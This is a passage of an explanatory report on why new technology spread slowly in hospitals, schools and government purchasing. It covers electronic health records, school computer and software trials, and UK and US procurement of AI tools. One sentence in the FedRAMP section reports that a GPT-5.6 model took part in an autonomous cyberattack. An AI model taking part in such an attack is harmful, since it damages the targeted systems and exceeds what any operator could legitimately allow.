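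By a rough estimate, the payments brought adoption forward by six or seven years. They added eight points a year for five years, or 40 points in total, and without them adoption would have risen by about six points a year. The true figure may be lower, because growth on an S-shaped curve speeds up in the middle without any help. The comparison group is also imperfect. According to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*, the money went to acute care hospitals, so the hospitals that didn't qualify were mostly of other kinds, such as psychiatric and long-term care hospitals, and might have adopted more slowly anyway. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain without the payments. The Congressional Budget Office noted in 2008 that governments had heavily subsidised the systems in most countries with high adoption among doctors.

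Hospitals were paid for having and using the software, not for getting better results. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services to populations* describes critics' view that this became a "check the box" exercise, which sped up basic functions but did little for the advanced ones that share data between hospitals or support clinical decisions.

### Who pays and who saves

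Hospitals and doctors needed this much money partly because they pay for a record system while others receive much of the benefit. Economists call this a split incentive. The Congressional Budget Office separated internal savings, which the buyer of the system keeps, from external savings, which go to another provider, an insurer or a patient.

For small practices, the Congressional Budget Office put the cost of a system at $25,000 to $45,000 per doctor, plus $3,000 to $9,000 a year to run it. Many practices also reported that output fell by 10% to 15% for at least several months while staff learned the software. In an invented example, the system shows a doctor each year that 200 tests, which would cost $100 each to repeat, have already been done elsewhere. If an outside laboratory would have run the repeats, insurers save the $20,000 because they pay the laboratory directly, and the doctor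 gets nothing. If the doctor would have run them in the office, the doctor loses $20,000 of income.

Whether a hospital gains financially from shorter stays depends on how the insurer pays. If the insurer pays by the day, a hospital that sends patients home sooner loses revenue and the insurer keeps the saving. If the insurer pays a fixed amount per admission, as Medicare generally does, the hospital keeps the saving.

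An insurer could solve the problem by paying for the doctor's system, but competition discourages this. Suppose one insurer covers 30% of the doctor's patients. If it pays for the system, it gets $6,000 of the $20,000 saving, and its rivals get the other $14,000 without paying. Patients can also change insurers every year, so a competitor may later benefit from the better health that an insurer pays for now. Each insurer therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay.

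The case for buying electronic records was much easier to make when the buyer kept the savings. Intermountain Healthcare, a group of hospitals and clinics based in Utah, told the Congressional Budget Office that its system cost about $2,500 per doctor and saved some doctors as much as $12,500 a year because they no longer paid typists to transcribe their dictated notes. Split incentives would also explain why practices computerized billing first, since a practice that bills faster keeps the money.

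### Kaiser, Veterans Affairs and England

In the US, organisations that both pay for care and provide it adopted electronic records earlier than others, as we would expect if split incentives delayed adoption. Kaiser Permanente, for example, is a private organisation whose health plan and hospitals have common ownership and whose doctors work for it. Its doctors used electronic records to deal with patients by phone or email, which cut unnecessary office visits. An ordinary practice would have lost the fees for those visits, but Kaiser saved the cost of providing them.

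The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the federal agency that provides healthcare to veterans, began using computers to manage clinical data in the 1970s. *Effect of the implementation of an enterprise-wide Electronic Health Record on productivity* reports that the VA had electronic records throughout its national system by 1999. That was a decade before Congress paid other hospitals to adopt them. The VA was therefore one of the earliest large adopters in American healthcare. Although it was government-owned and Kaiser was not, money flowed through both in a similar way.

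Among ordinary hospitals, too, for-profit ones did not lead in adopting electronic records. Jiang and colleagues found that 73% of government hospitals had a basic system in 2019, compared with 60% of for-profit hospitals and 93% of private non-profits. Comprehensive systems were about equally common in government hospitals (45%) and for-profit hospitals (43%). These figures are weak evidence that government ownership helps adoption, because they don't adjust for size and large hospitals were well ahead of small ones.

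England's National Health Service is also both payer and provider, but its attempt to introduce electronic records went badly. In 2002 the government launched the National Programme for IT, which bought record systems centrally for hospitals across the country. Bronsoler, Doyle and Van Reenen (2021), in *The Impact of Healthcare IT on Clinical Quality, Productivity and Workers*, describe it as a failed attempt that cost $16 billion. In 2011 a parliamentary committee concluded that the health department could not achieve its original aim of an electronic record for every patient. Bronsoler and colleagues point out that England had a single insurer and didn't pay doctors a fee for each service, so the way American healthcare is paid for can't be the whole explanation.

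Central buying may have been part of the problem. Doctors and nurses know much more about delivering care than the senior managers who choose the software. Bronsoler and colleagues cite evidence that systems rarely spread without doctors' support, and that nurses quickly work around tools they consider unhelpful. The VA system was national too, but local clinicians developed it with central software engineers. Two cases are too few to show that the clinicians' involvement made the difference, but that explanation fits what happened when hospitals elsewhere bought systems that did not suit their staff.

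### What hospitals saved

The most informative study of hospital costs, *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (Dranove, Forman and colleagues, 2012), followed thousands of American community hospitals from 1996 to 2009, before the federal payments. It compared each hospital's operating cost per admission before and after adopting electronic records, allowing for nationwide trends and for differences in size, ownership and local population. It analysed basic systems, such as a patient database or simple electronic ordering, separately from advanced ones, in which doctors enter their own orders and notes.

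On average, costs did not fall. In many of the estimates they rose by one or two percent. But results differed greatly between places. Dranove and colleagues singled out the quarter of counties with the largest share of firms in industries that make or rely heavily on information technology (IT). From the third year after adoption, costs had changed as follows:

| Hospital's location | Basic system | Advanced system |
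|---|---|---|
| IT-intensive counties | −3.4% | −2.2% |
| Other counties | +1.3% | +3.8% |

The 1.3% rise is too small to distinguish from zero, and the 2.2% fall is only marginally significant. For a hospital with the sample's average costs of $61 million a year, the basic system cut annual costs by about $2.1 million in a favourable location, and the advanced system raised them by $2.3 million in an unfavourable one.

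Skilled workers seem to account for much of the difference. Hospitals did better if other hospitals nearby employed many programmers, while programmers in other industries had no detectable effect. Hospitals with their own software experience had lower costs in the first three years of an advanced system, but after that the inexperienced ones caught up. A hospital can apparently gain this experience in a few years, but it can't easily create a local pool of people who understand both medicine and software. Milwaukee's hospitals did unusually well with advanced systems because Epic, the largest supplier, is based less than 90 minutes' drive away.

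Dranove and colleagues describe a large teaching hospital where the IT department set up the records for the severely ill patients at its main site. Doctors at its smaller sites had to click through many screens to deal with routine complaints while patients waited. To fix this, the hospital's skilled staff had to adapt the software to each kind of user and decide who was responsible for keeping records up to date.

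Hospitals choose when to adopt, so those in IT-intensive counties might have been about to cut costs for other reasons. Dranove and colleagues checked this using factors that affected adoption but had little to do with a hospital's own costs, such as its distance from suppliers, and the pattern held. Two other limits are harder to address. Their cost measure leaves out most doctors' pay, so it misses the extra hours doctors spent at the screen. The hospitals they studied also bought their systems before Congress offered large subsidies, and hospitals that adopted later only because of the subsidies may have had less local expertise and done worse.

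### What insurers saved

Medicare, the largest American insurer, does not seem to have saved money when hospitals adopted electronic records, although the split-incentive argument assumes that insurers would save if doctors bought the systems. Agha (2014), in *The effects of health information technology on the costs and quality*, compared hospitals before and after adoption, using 2.5 million Medicare admissions to about 3,900 hospitals between 1998 and 2005. Billed charges rose by 1.3%, and there were no savings even five years after adoption. Deaths, harmful drug reactions and readmissions changed little. The earlier thesis version, Agha's *Essays on Health Economics and Technology Adoption* (2011), puts the change in mortality at −0.03 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.36 to +0.30, so a large benefit for the average patient is unlikely.

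One reason is that doctors used the systems to do more. *Association of electronic health records with cost savings in a national sample* cites a study in which doctors with electronic access to results may have ordered 40% to 70% more tests per patient, when supporters had expected fewer. Hospitals may also have become better at billing. Insurers pay more for sicker patients, and software can prompt staff to record every complication. Bronsoler and colleagues review a study by Ganju and colleagues, which found that patients appeared sicker on paper after hospitals introduced electronic ordering, but only at hospitals outside a Medicare programme that checks for inflated bills. Adler-Milstein and Jha found no such effect, but they used only four years of data.

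These results weaken the claim that split incentives alone held back adoption, since insurers had little reason to subsidise a system that raised their bills. But incentives also affect how doctors use the software. If a practice earns money from each test, seeing last month's result on a screen won't necessarily lead it to order fewer. Kaiser's doctors did use their records to avoid visits. The Congressional Budget Office made the same point in 2008, warning that RAND's 2005 forecast of about $80 billion in annual savings assumed changes in healthcare that the software couldn't bring about.

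### Output and quality of care

Studies of output are fewer and somewhat more favourable. Lee, McCullough and Town estimated that IT brought very high returns in extra output at 309 Californian hospitals between 1998 and 2007. Dranove and colleagues describe the overall effect in this work as small. Both can be true, because IT was a small part of hospital spending, as it was in the large firms of the 1990s. But this kind of study usually measures output as revenue minus purchased supplies, so a hospital that became better at billing would appear more productive even if it treated the same patients in the same way.

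The gains were uneven inside organisations too. Bhargava and Mishra followed 87 doctors at 12 clinics. Once the systems were established, internists, who mostly look information up, did about 1% more work, while paediatricians did 2% less and family doctors 5% less. Paediatricians and family doctors have to type in a lot of information, the task that AI note-taking tools are now designed to take over. Hitt and Tambe found that productivity in 304 New York State nursing homes rose by about 1% after adoption, and by an extra 1.5% or more in homes that involved staff more in decisions and problem-solving.

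The VA reported far larger gains, with productivity rising by nearly 6% a year after 1999. Its electronic records were only one part of a redesign of the whole organisation that began in 1995, so the gains can't all be due to the software. Most other hospitals did not attempt such a redesign.

Most of the benefit seems to have gone to patients, and it came late. Bronsoler and colleagues reviewed 975 papers and summarised 65 in detail. In one review of medical studies published from 2007 to 2010, about 60% found a clear improvement. In another covering 2011 to 2017, 30 of 37 did. Hospitals may have learned to use the systems better, but many of these studies only compare hospitals with and without the software, and better hospitals may have bought it first. More careful studies found smaller effects. Lin and colleagues, using Medicare data for 2008 to 2013, found that new functions reduced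 deaths only after several years. McCullough and colleagues found benefits for the sickest patients with pneumonia and heart failure, which an average over all patients could easily hide.

Counts of activity can miss gains in health care too. RAND's *Productivity Gains from Health IT Must Await Bigger Changes to Health System* (2012) gives the example of a clinic that looks less productive because it has replaced some visits with phone calls or emails, even if patients find these more convenient.

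### What was special about healthcare

Bronsoler and colleagues compared their findings on hospitals with studies of private firms and found that gains in both were positive on average, very uneven and slow to arrive. Hospitals in IT-intensive counties began to save money within about three years, so they were not obviously slower than the large firms that needed five to seven years for the full gain. Hospitals elsewhere still had higher costs six years after adoption, but many firms also gained little from their computers.

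The larger differences were in adoption. A bank can introduce new software without much help from its competitors, but a medical record is more useful if neighbouring hospitals can read it. Miller and Tucker found that each additional hospital to adopt electronic records made others in its area 7% more likely to adopt them. Privacy laws made sharing harder, and the same researchers found that adoption fell by about 24% in states that tightened them. Three suppliers held over 65% of the market, and they had a commercial reason to make their systems hard to connect with others. Mistakes during the changeover could also injure patients, which made hospitals more cautious than most firms need to be. Competition between hospitals is often weak, so they, like police departments, are under less pressure than firms to reorganise around a new system.

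## Why did computers change schools so little?

American schools connected their classrooms to the internet before most American hospitals had electronic records. In 1994, 3% of public school teaching rooms had internet access, according to the National Center for Education Statistics' *Public schools and instructional rooms with internet access, by selected school characteristics* (2009). The share passed half in 1998 and reached 94% in 2005.

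| Autumn | Classrooms with internet access | Same, in the poorest schools | Pupils per connected computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 3% | 2% | not available |
| 1996 | 14% | 5% | not available |
| 1998 | 51% | 38% | 12.1 |
| 2000 | 77% | 60% | 6.6 |
| 2002 | 92% | 89% | 4.8 |
| 2005 | 94% | 91% | 3.8 |

The poorest schools, where at least 75% of pupils qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, started late but had nearly caught up by 2002. Across all schools, the climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling took about five and a half years, a rate of r = 0.8 in the diffusion formula. Federal money probably helped. The E-rate programme, which Congress set up in 1996, gave schools and libraries discounts on internet services and had committed $5.8 billion by February 2001, according to the National Center for Education Statistics' *Internet Access in U.S. Public Schools and Classrooms*.

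According to *Libraries and Educational Technology*, a chapter of a federal statistical digest, the share of pupils using computers at school rose from 70% in 1997 to 83% in 2003, when 56% of American workers used one at work. Neither figure shows how long people spent using computers, but it would be hard to argue that schools gained little because they lacked them.

### What pupils learned

*Technology and Education* (2016), Bulman and Fairlie's review of the economic research, found mixed evidence with "a pattern of null results". It lists 13 studies of computers, internet connections and laptops in schools. Most found no statistically detectable effect on test scores. Only two found clear gains, one in language at English primary schools and the other in writing in Maine. The Maine study compared scores before and after the state gave out laptops, with no comparison group, so other changes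 in those years could explain the rise. E-rate subsidies got Californian schools online, but test scores there didn't improve.

Teaching software did better. Four of the six software studies in the review found gains, all in mathematics, and three of those four were in India, Ecuador and China. Bulman and Fairlie suggest that the software may have replaced weaker lessons in developing countries, and that good mathematics software may be easier to write than good language software.

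In the United States, Congress ordered a large trial of commercial software. The Department of Education picked 16 products, and 439 teachers in 132 schools took part (Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues, 2007, *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products*). Researchers randomly assigned teachers within each school to use a product or not. The second year covered ten products, and Mathematica's final report, of the same title, found a statistically significant gain from only one, a fourth-grade reading program. It would move a typical pupil from the 50th to the 54th percentile, according to Education Week (2009). That is about 0.1 standard deviations (SD), the usual unit for effects on test scores.

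The evidence is mixed on whether teachers needed more practice. Two algebra products produced similar gains, but only for pupils whose teachers had used the same product two years in a row. In a Californian school district that gave every pupil a laptop, scores fell in the first year and recovered in the second, much like the J-curve in firms. But across all ten products in the Mathematica trial, teachers' experience made no systematic difference, and average use of the software fell in the second year.

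Waiting much longer didn't help in Peru, which took part in One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave laptops to pupils in more than 40 countries. *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) followed a trial in 531 rural schools for ten years. It found no significant effect on academic performance, finishing school or university enrolment, and some evidence that pupils moved up through the grades more slowly. Teachers received some training but made little use of the technology in class. Like the police departments that computerised without reorganising, these schools saw no measurable gain for a decade or more.

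### A trial in Delhi

The best-known success is a trial of Mindspark, a program by the Indian firm Educational Initiatives. The program tests each pupil, sets work at their level and adjusts the difficulty after every activity. For *Disrupting Education?* (2017), Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian recruited 619 pupils from five public schools in Delhi and used a lottery to offer about half of them free places at after-school centres. The centres ran 90-minute sessions six days a week. Pupils spent half of each session on the software and half in a group of about 15 with a teaching assistant.

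The published version of *Disrupting Education?* (2019) reports that after four and a half months, pupils who won a place by lottery scored 0.37 SD higher in mathematics and 0.23 SD higher in Hindi than those who lost. The mathematics gain would move a typical pupil from the 50th to about the 64th percentile. It is an average over all the winners, who attended only 58% of sessions.

The program changed the level of the teaching. The average sixth-grader in the trial was about two and a half years behind the mathematics curriculum, and the average ninth-grader about four and a half. Pupils in the same grade spanned five or six grade levels. A teacher working through the grade's textbook would have been teaching material that most of the class couldn't follow. Among pupils who lost the lottery, the weakest third made no detectable progress over the period. With the software, the weakest pupils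 gained about as much as the strongest.

Extra hours alone probably don't explain the result. Berry and Mukherjee studied an after-school programme in Delhi at the same time, in which tutors taught the grade-level curriculum to groups of up to 20 without software. Pupils attended for a full year, and their scores didn't improve. Muralidharan and colleagues' trial can't fully separate the effect of the software from that of the assistant, though, and they suggest interpreting their result as the effect of software on an instructor's productivity.

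The centres cost about $15 per pupil a month without subsidy, compared with about $22 in the public schools. But the pupils still went to school, so the $15 came on top of the $22. Parents were unwilling to pay even a subsidised fee of $3, and all three centres closed soon after the experiment.

Muralidharan and Singh (2025), *Adapting for scale*, then tested the software, Mindspark, during the school day in 40 public schools in Rajasthan, chosen at random from 80. About 6,500 pupils a year used it. Each chosen school got a computer laboratory and a modestly paid assistant to run it, and head teachers rewrote the timetable so that each grade spent six of its 48 weekly periods there. After 18 months, pupils in these schools were 0.22 SD ahead of pupils in the other 40 in mathematics and 0.20 SD ahead in Hindi. Those other pupils had gained 0.47 and 0.31 SD in that time, so the software added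 about half as much again in mathematics and two-thirds in Hindi.

This was a real productivity gain, though its size varied a lot. The programme cost about $39 per pupil a year. In the middle grades it raised spending on the two subjects by 27%, while learning in mathematics doubled, so learning per dollar rose by about 57%. In primary mathematics spending rose by 15% and learning by 22%, so learning per dollar rose by only about 6%. The middle-school figure somewhat overstates the gain, because schools there also gave the two subjects about 25% more time, partly taken from other subjects.

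Mindspark took a long time to get from the trial to ordinary schools. The Delhi lottery was in 2015. By 2024–25 the software was running in 2,217 Indian government schools, while Rajasthan alone has about 10,000 schools of the type in the second trial. A school system that wanted these gains had to wait years for someone to work out how to fit the software into a timetable.

### Where the money and lesson time go

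Bulman and Fairlie explain the weak results with a simple model. A school faces two limits:

ordinary spending + computer spending ≤ budget

ordinary teaching time + computer time ≤ school day

Schools that buy computers have less money for teachers and books, and time students spend at a screen takes away from time with the teacher. Computers therefore raise learning only if they do more good than what they replace. If a school was already dividing its money and time well, pushing it to use more technology can't improve results and may make them worse.

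In most of the studies, governments gave schools extra money for equipment, so schools didn't have to cut other spending. A positive result therefore wouldn't have shown that computers were the best use of the money. Many studies found no benefit even with the extra money, which suggests that computer time was displacing useful teaching. Some of that time may have been wasted altogether. A study of whether broadband distracted pupils in Portugal found that heavier use lowered results considerably.

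Two experiments in India by the economist Leigh Linden tested the displacement argument directly. Scores fell sharply when software replaced ordinary lessons. They rose slightly when pupils used it outside school hours, though Linden couldn't distinguish that gain from zero. These schools were well run, so the lessons lost were probably good ones. In rural China, by contrast, mathematics games replaced a computer skills class and raised mathematics scores by 0.17 standard deviations. A trial in three American districts found that algebra software helped, and there was some evidence that it helped more in bigger classes. Pupils in a big class spend more time waiting while the teacher helps others, and the software can fill that time.

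On this reading, the American trial that found almost no effect is less discouraging. The software replaced ordinary teaching, so the result means an hour with it was about as good as an hour without it. That could be worth a lot if it were cheaper, but the school still paid a teacher to be in the room and now had to pay for software and computers too.

In a hypothetical example, a school has 500 pupils, 25 teachers and a budget of $5 million, or $10,000 per pupil. It buys each pupil a $600 laptop that lasts three years, which costs $100,000 a year in total. If it keeps all its teachers, its cost per pupil rises to $10,200, and learning has to rise by 2% to keep productivity level. If the software let each teacher take 22 pupils instead of 20, the school would need only 23 teachers. At $100,000 a teacher, it would save $200,000 a year, twice the cost of the laptops. Schools can rarely do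 this because the timetable puts one teacher in each room and a law or union contract often limits class size. Parents also rely on schools to look after their children, which laptops can't do.

A bank has more freedom than a school to reorganise work around computers. Cash machines let it staff a branch with fewer clerks or have them sell loans instead. A retailer that links its tills to its warehouse can reorder stock automatically and stop paying people to count it. The wholesaler that Brynjolfsson and Hitt described also gained by reorganising how it handled stock. Schools mostly fitted computers into the existing timetable, much as factory owners once attached electric motors to their old drive shafts. This comparison is based on reasoning about how work is organised, not on measured results, and plenty of firms also got little from their computers.

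In the Rajasthan trial, the software still depended on paid staff. In the third year the programme cut the laboratory assistants from one per school to one for every three or four schools, and use of the software fell to about half its previous level. Use recovered within a few months, after the organisers noticed the drop in the usage data and worked with the schools, so some of the labour was probably unnecessary. An American tutoring programme that Muralidharan and Singh cite saved more. It replaced part of the tutors' work with software and got similar gains for 30% less than an earlier version that used only human tutors.

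In 2008, forecasters expected half of American high school courses to be online within about a decade, but colleges have gone further with online courses than schools have. Online courses cost less per student, but Bulman and Fairlie report that students learned less in fully online courses than in a classroom. Courses that mixed online and classroom teaching did about as well as ordinary ones, including in an experiment at six college campuses. A mixed course that uses fewer paid hours is more productive, even though a study of test scores would show no effect.

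### Could the tests have missed the gains?

Some defenders of school computers argue that pupils gain in ways that tests don't pick up, and the two Indian trials give this some support. In Delhi the lottery winners did no better than the losers on their schools' own mathematics exams, despite large gains on the researchers' tests. In Rajasthan there was no significant effect on school exams in either subject. The exams covered the official curriculum for each grade, but more than 97% of the mathematics questions the software gave eighth-graders were below that level, so a pupil who climbed from third-grade to fifth-grade arithmetic would still fail an eighth-grade paper.

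If official statisticians had adjusted for quality using the Rajasthan exams, they would have recorded higher costs and no extra output, and therefore a fall in productivity. But a better test of the same two subjects was enough to detect the gains. The trials don't support the broader claim that computers bring benefits no test could detect.

The evidence for that broader claim is mostly about computer skills. In Peru the laptops clearly improved pupils' ability to use a computer, though not their general cognitive skills. In Colombia, schools that received computers for language teaching used them mainly in computer science classes. Some economists call computer skills undeniably useful, while others find little sign that employers pay extra for them. The Peruvian pupils were no more likely to finish school or go to university, which is some evidence that the skills didn't matter a great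 deal, but they could still raise pay in jobs that don't require a degree.

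## How do purchasing and approval rules slow new tools?

Before a hospital, school or government office can adopt an AI tool, somebody has to justify the cost, choose a supplier, check the product and sign a contract. Private firms do most of this too, but public bodies do it under laws that require open competition and equal treatment of suppliers, often with money they have to spend within the year.

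### The steps of a purchase

Suppose a British department wants an AI assistant for 5,000 caseworkers. It first writes a business case setting out the need, cost and expected benefit, which finance officials have to approve. The quickest way to buy is then usually through a framework, a list of suppliers who have already competed for a place and agreed terms. The department can order from the list directly or after a short competition. If no framework fits, it advertises the contract and runs its own competition.

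Security staff check where the data will go and who can reach them. Data protection staff assess the risk to the people whose records the tool will read. Lawyers then settle the contract, including how the department can leave it. After that the department can connect the tool to its systems, train people and roll it out.

Published figures mostly cover only part of this sequence.

| Purchase | Typical time | Period covered |
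|---|---|---|
| UK order from a framework | 2 to 12 weeks | choosing a supplier to award |
| UK competition with working prototypes | 6 to 10 weeks | tender to award |
| UK standard competition | 24 weeks or more | tender to award |
| US defence contract, $250,000 to under $50 million | 29 days (median, 2022) | request for offers to award |
| US defence contract, $50 million or more | 255 days (median, 2022) | request for offers to award |

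The British times are planning figures, not measured averages. The American ones come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In the GAO data, the median time has risen by 70 days for the largest contracts since 2019 and fallen by a week for smaller ones. GAO counts from when an agency asks for offers, so its figures leave out months spent on a business case.

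Suppliers report longer waits. In a survey by Stotles, which sells software to companies bidding for public contracts, 63% said closing a British public sector deal took 3 to 12 months, and 28% said it took longer. They probably count from their first sales call. New British procurement notices record the time from first need to signed contract, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *The UK Procurement Act one year on* (2026), so better figures should follow.

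The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wanted an AI agent for GOV.UK, the UK government's website, to guide people through events such as finding a new job. On 25 March 2025 it published *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025), a notice inviting early talks with suppliers. techUK's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025) reported the tender itself on 1 September, more than five months later. Companies would build prototypes for 12 months without pay, and the government would start a paid national purchase only if the pilots worked. If that purchase took the standard 24 weeks, the contract would come nearly two years after the first notice, not counting the time needed to choose the pilot companies. The pilot accounts for more than half of that time, though, and a careful bank would also test a new kind of product.

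Britain can buy new tools faster. A tool to speed up planning decisions went through a newer procedure that, according to techUK (2025), included a two-week contest to build a working prototype. On 31 August 2026 the government opened the first four competitions in a £100 million scheme to buy and test British AI (Salvador, 2026). About three months later, on 2 December, the Cabinet Office (2026) named the first two winners, apparently of the same scheme.

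An insurer buying the same assistant for 5,000 claims handlers would also need a business case and a security check, and the same data protection law would apply. But it could skip the public advertisement, the formal scoring of every bid, the compulsory pause before signing and the risk of a legal challenge from a losing bidder. It could also let staff try two products and sign with the better one. Firms don't have to publish notices of what they buy, so there is little data on how long their purchases take. If the other checks take equally long, the department's extra delay is roughly the length of its competition, which is a few weeks through a framework and about six months without one. Purchasing law can therefore explain a lag of months, but a lag of years would need another cause, such as a very large contract or a missed budget round.

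### Three agreements and no place on the list

A purchasing framework saves time only if it offers the product a department wants. In 2025 the British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to work together on AI in public services. As Hill pointed out in *Why we need a Scaling State* (5 October 2026), the agreements left purchasing unchanged. None of the three companies was on G-Cloud 14, the AI Dynamic Purchasing System or two other frameworks, and Hill writes that the government buys almost all its technology through these four. When an MP asked in March 2026 whether the agreements had measurable deliverables, the minister replied that their purpose was "to support industry cooperation", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

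Government buyers could already get AI models through G-Cloud, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google resell access to them alongside cloud services. Hill says civil servants consistently report that their commercial teams don't know whether buying one company's AI through another counts as a new procurement. This route is accepted, so some of the delay came from uncertainty about the rules. Clear advice could remove that uncertainty without a change in the law.

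Other rules do constrain buyers. On the AI Dynamic Purchasing System, which had 219 suppliers, a buyer has to run a competition for each purchase. The buyer's list of eligible suppliers is valid for only two working days, because new suppliers may join at any time and leaving out an eligible one could breach the regulations, according to the Government Commercial Agency. A department can't invite only the five companies it already wants to hear from.

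The gap has since narrowed. G-Cloud 14 expired on 28 October 2026, according to IT Channel Oxygen. Its successor had already launched in August and is worth about £14 billion over four years, according to Government Technology's *G-Cloud 15 launches* (2026). The new framework includes two listings from the reseller Generation Digital, *Anthropic (Claude)* and *OpenAI ChatGPT API Codex LLM*. In both, the reseller states that it does not yet have a Cyber Essentials certificate, the government-backed proof of basic security, and that buyers can't control where their data are stored. A cautious department might well decide not to buy on those grounds, so a listing doesn't complete the security step.

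Hill's post introduces *The Scaling State* (2026), a paper by the think tank Re:State. Accenture, which sells technology services to governments and would gain from easier purchasing, supported the paper. The facts about the frameworks are easy to check, but Hill's description of "paralysis and indecision" in commercial teams is based on conversations with officials.

### The one-dollar chatbots

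The United States, by contrast, made AI tools easier to buy. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole federal government, announced that agencies could get ChatGPT for $1 each through an existing catalogue of pre-approved suppliers (GSA, 2025). Within a week it announced a similar $1 offer for Claude (GSA, 2025), and then one for Google's Gemini at $0.47 per agency (GSA, 2025). Agencies could buy these tools without running their own competitions, at prices too low to need a budget line.

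By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). That is very fast for an organisation of this size, but the figure counts people with access rather than users. OpenAI put its own users at just over a million across federal, state and local government combined.

The cheap offers have mostly ended.

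| Product | Offer from August 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off pay-per-use prices for 27 months from 1 October 2026 |
| Claude | $1 (per user, in later press reports) | 40% off pay-per-use prices, with no minimum purchase |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | same offer, extended to 28 February 2027 |

GSA (2026) gives the new ChatGPT terms. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) gives the Claude terms, and *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) covers the Gemini extension.

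Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, warned in March 2026 that agencies would lose their bargaining power once staff depended on AI tools. She worried less about technical barriers to switching than about habit, since people who have built months of work into one chatbot don't want to move. Federal purchasing rules also treat suppliers' pricing below cost to win business as a risk. The renewals look better than her argument would suggest, with discounts of 40% and 50% and no minimum spend. But an agency that paid $1 last year now pays for every use, and nobody yet knows what a full year will cost.

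Pay-per-use pricing also fits badly with a fixed annual budget. Wilkinson cites the analyst firm Gartner, which finds such costs difficult to predict, and Forrester, which warns that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill. If an agency budgets $2 million and its staff use $4 million, it has to find the other $2 million during the year or cut people off. Private firms have moved to the same pricing, but a firm whose staff are getting good value from a tool can decide to spend more.

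The American arrangement also shortens the security step. Cloud services for federal agencies need authorisation under a programme called FedRAMP, which checks a service once so that many agencies can rely on the result. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached government in August 2026 through a version of ChatGPT that already had this authorisation. Agencies got the new models without waiting for a new supplier to clear the process. However, one of the models had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack only weeks earlier, which is a reason to review an approved service again when the model inside it changes.

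### Approval and payment for clinical tools

A tool that diagnoses or treats patients also needs a safety regulator to allow it on the market and an insurer or health service to agree to pay for its use. This can take years. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that checks eye photographs for damage from diabetes without a specialist, in April 2018. Doctors got a dedicated billing code for such tests in January 2021, and Medicare set a national payment rate from January 2022, nearly four years after the authorisation.

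A clinic that bought the software in 2018 would have had no reliable way to charge for the test. Practices that bought electronic records had a similar problem, since they paid for the systems while insurers stood to save. Private hospitals wait for the same two decisions as public ones, so this delay adds to healthcare's lag behind industries where firms can sell a new product as soon as it works.

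In the United States, software that drafts a doctor's notes doesn't normally need the regulator's clearance, and the typing time it saves can cover its cost. In England, the health service's 2025 guidance treats tools that summarise consultations as likely to be medical devices, so suppliers have to register them. Clinical approval is worth waiting for when it protects patients from a test that misses disease, but the benefit is much smaller for a note that the doctor reads and corrects before signing.

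### Annual budgets and old systems

Budget cycles also delay new tools. An American federal agency submits its budget request about a year before the fiscal year begins. If it finds a useful tool a month later, it must wait roughly two years for money from its next request, unless it can take funds from something else. Firms have annual budgets too, but a chief executive can change them at short notice. According to Re:State, only one in five respondents to a 2025 British government review felt that the funding model enabled effective investment in digital services.

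Much of the technology budget also goes to existing systems, which leaves less for new tools. American federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on information technology, typically about 80% of it on running and maintaining what they already have. In Britain, the government estimated in 2021 that £2.3 billion of the £4.7 billion central government spent on technology in 2019 went on keeping outdated systems running. Its 2025 review classed 28% of central government systems as legacy, meaning outdated and hard to support, up from 26% a year earlier.

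The American figure includes maintenance of modern systems, and large firms also spend heavily on upkeep. Even so, if upkeep takes $80 billion of a $100 billion budget, a 5% rise in its cost uses up $4 billion, a fifth of the money left for anything new. Old systems also slow the rollout of AI, because an assistant can't help with a claim if it can't read the record. A House of Commons committee listed both old systems and the government's purchasing frameworks as barriers to AI. AI that rewrites old software cheaply could ease the problem.

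Annual budgets can also make agencies buy too fast. If unspent money goes back to the Treasury, a manager with funds left in September, when the fiscal year ends, has a strong incentive to spend them. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, tested this using US federal contract records. Agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week before it, nearly 9% of the year's total. Technology projects that started in that week had substantially lower quality ratings than others.

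The lower ratings suggest that some of the year-end money went to worse projects. The surge could have been harmless if agencies were only holding reserves in case of an emergency. The Department of Justice, which had special permission to carry unspent technology money into later years, did not show the same drop in quality, which points to the expiry rule as the cause. An agency can therefore wait two years for money to buy a good tool, then rush to buy a poor one in the last week of September before its funds expire.

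### What the rules protect

Competition rules exist because officials spend other people's money. An official could give a contract to a friend or take a bribe for it, and taxpayers couldn't switch governments the way customers switch shops. Advertising the contract and scoring bids in writing leaves a record that auditors and losing bidders can check. Losing bidders often do. In the United States they can protest to GAO, which reported that it decided every protest in fiscal year 2025 within 100 days (GAO, 2025). Most of the delay from this fairly strong safeguard therefore lasts no more than about 14 weeks, and it affects only contracts that somebody disputes.

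Open purchasing rules also let new suppliers compete. *Public procurement in the national interest*, from the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, calls it critical that purchasing encourages new suppliers to enter and grow. Without that competition, buyers tend to keep their current suppliers. In the Stotles survey, 62% of suppliers had contracts of one to three years and 19% had contracts of three to five years.

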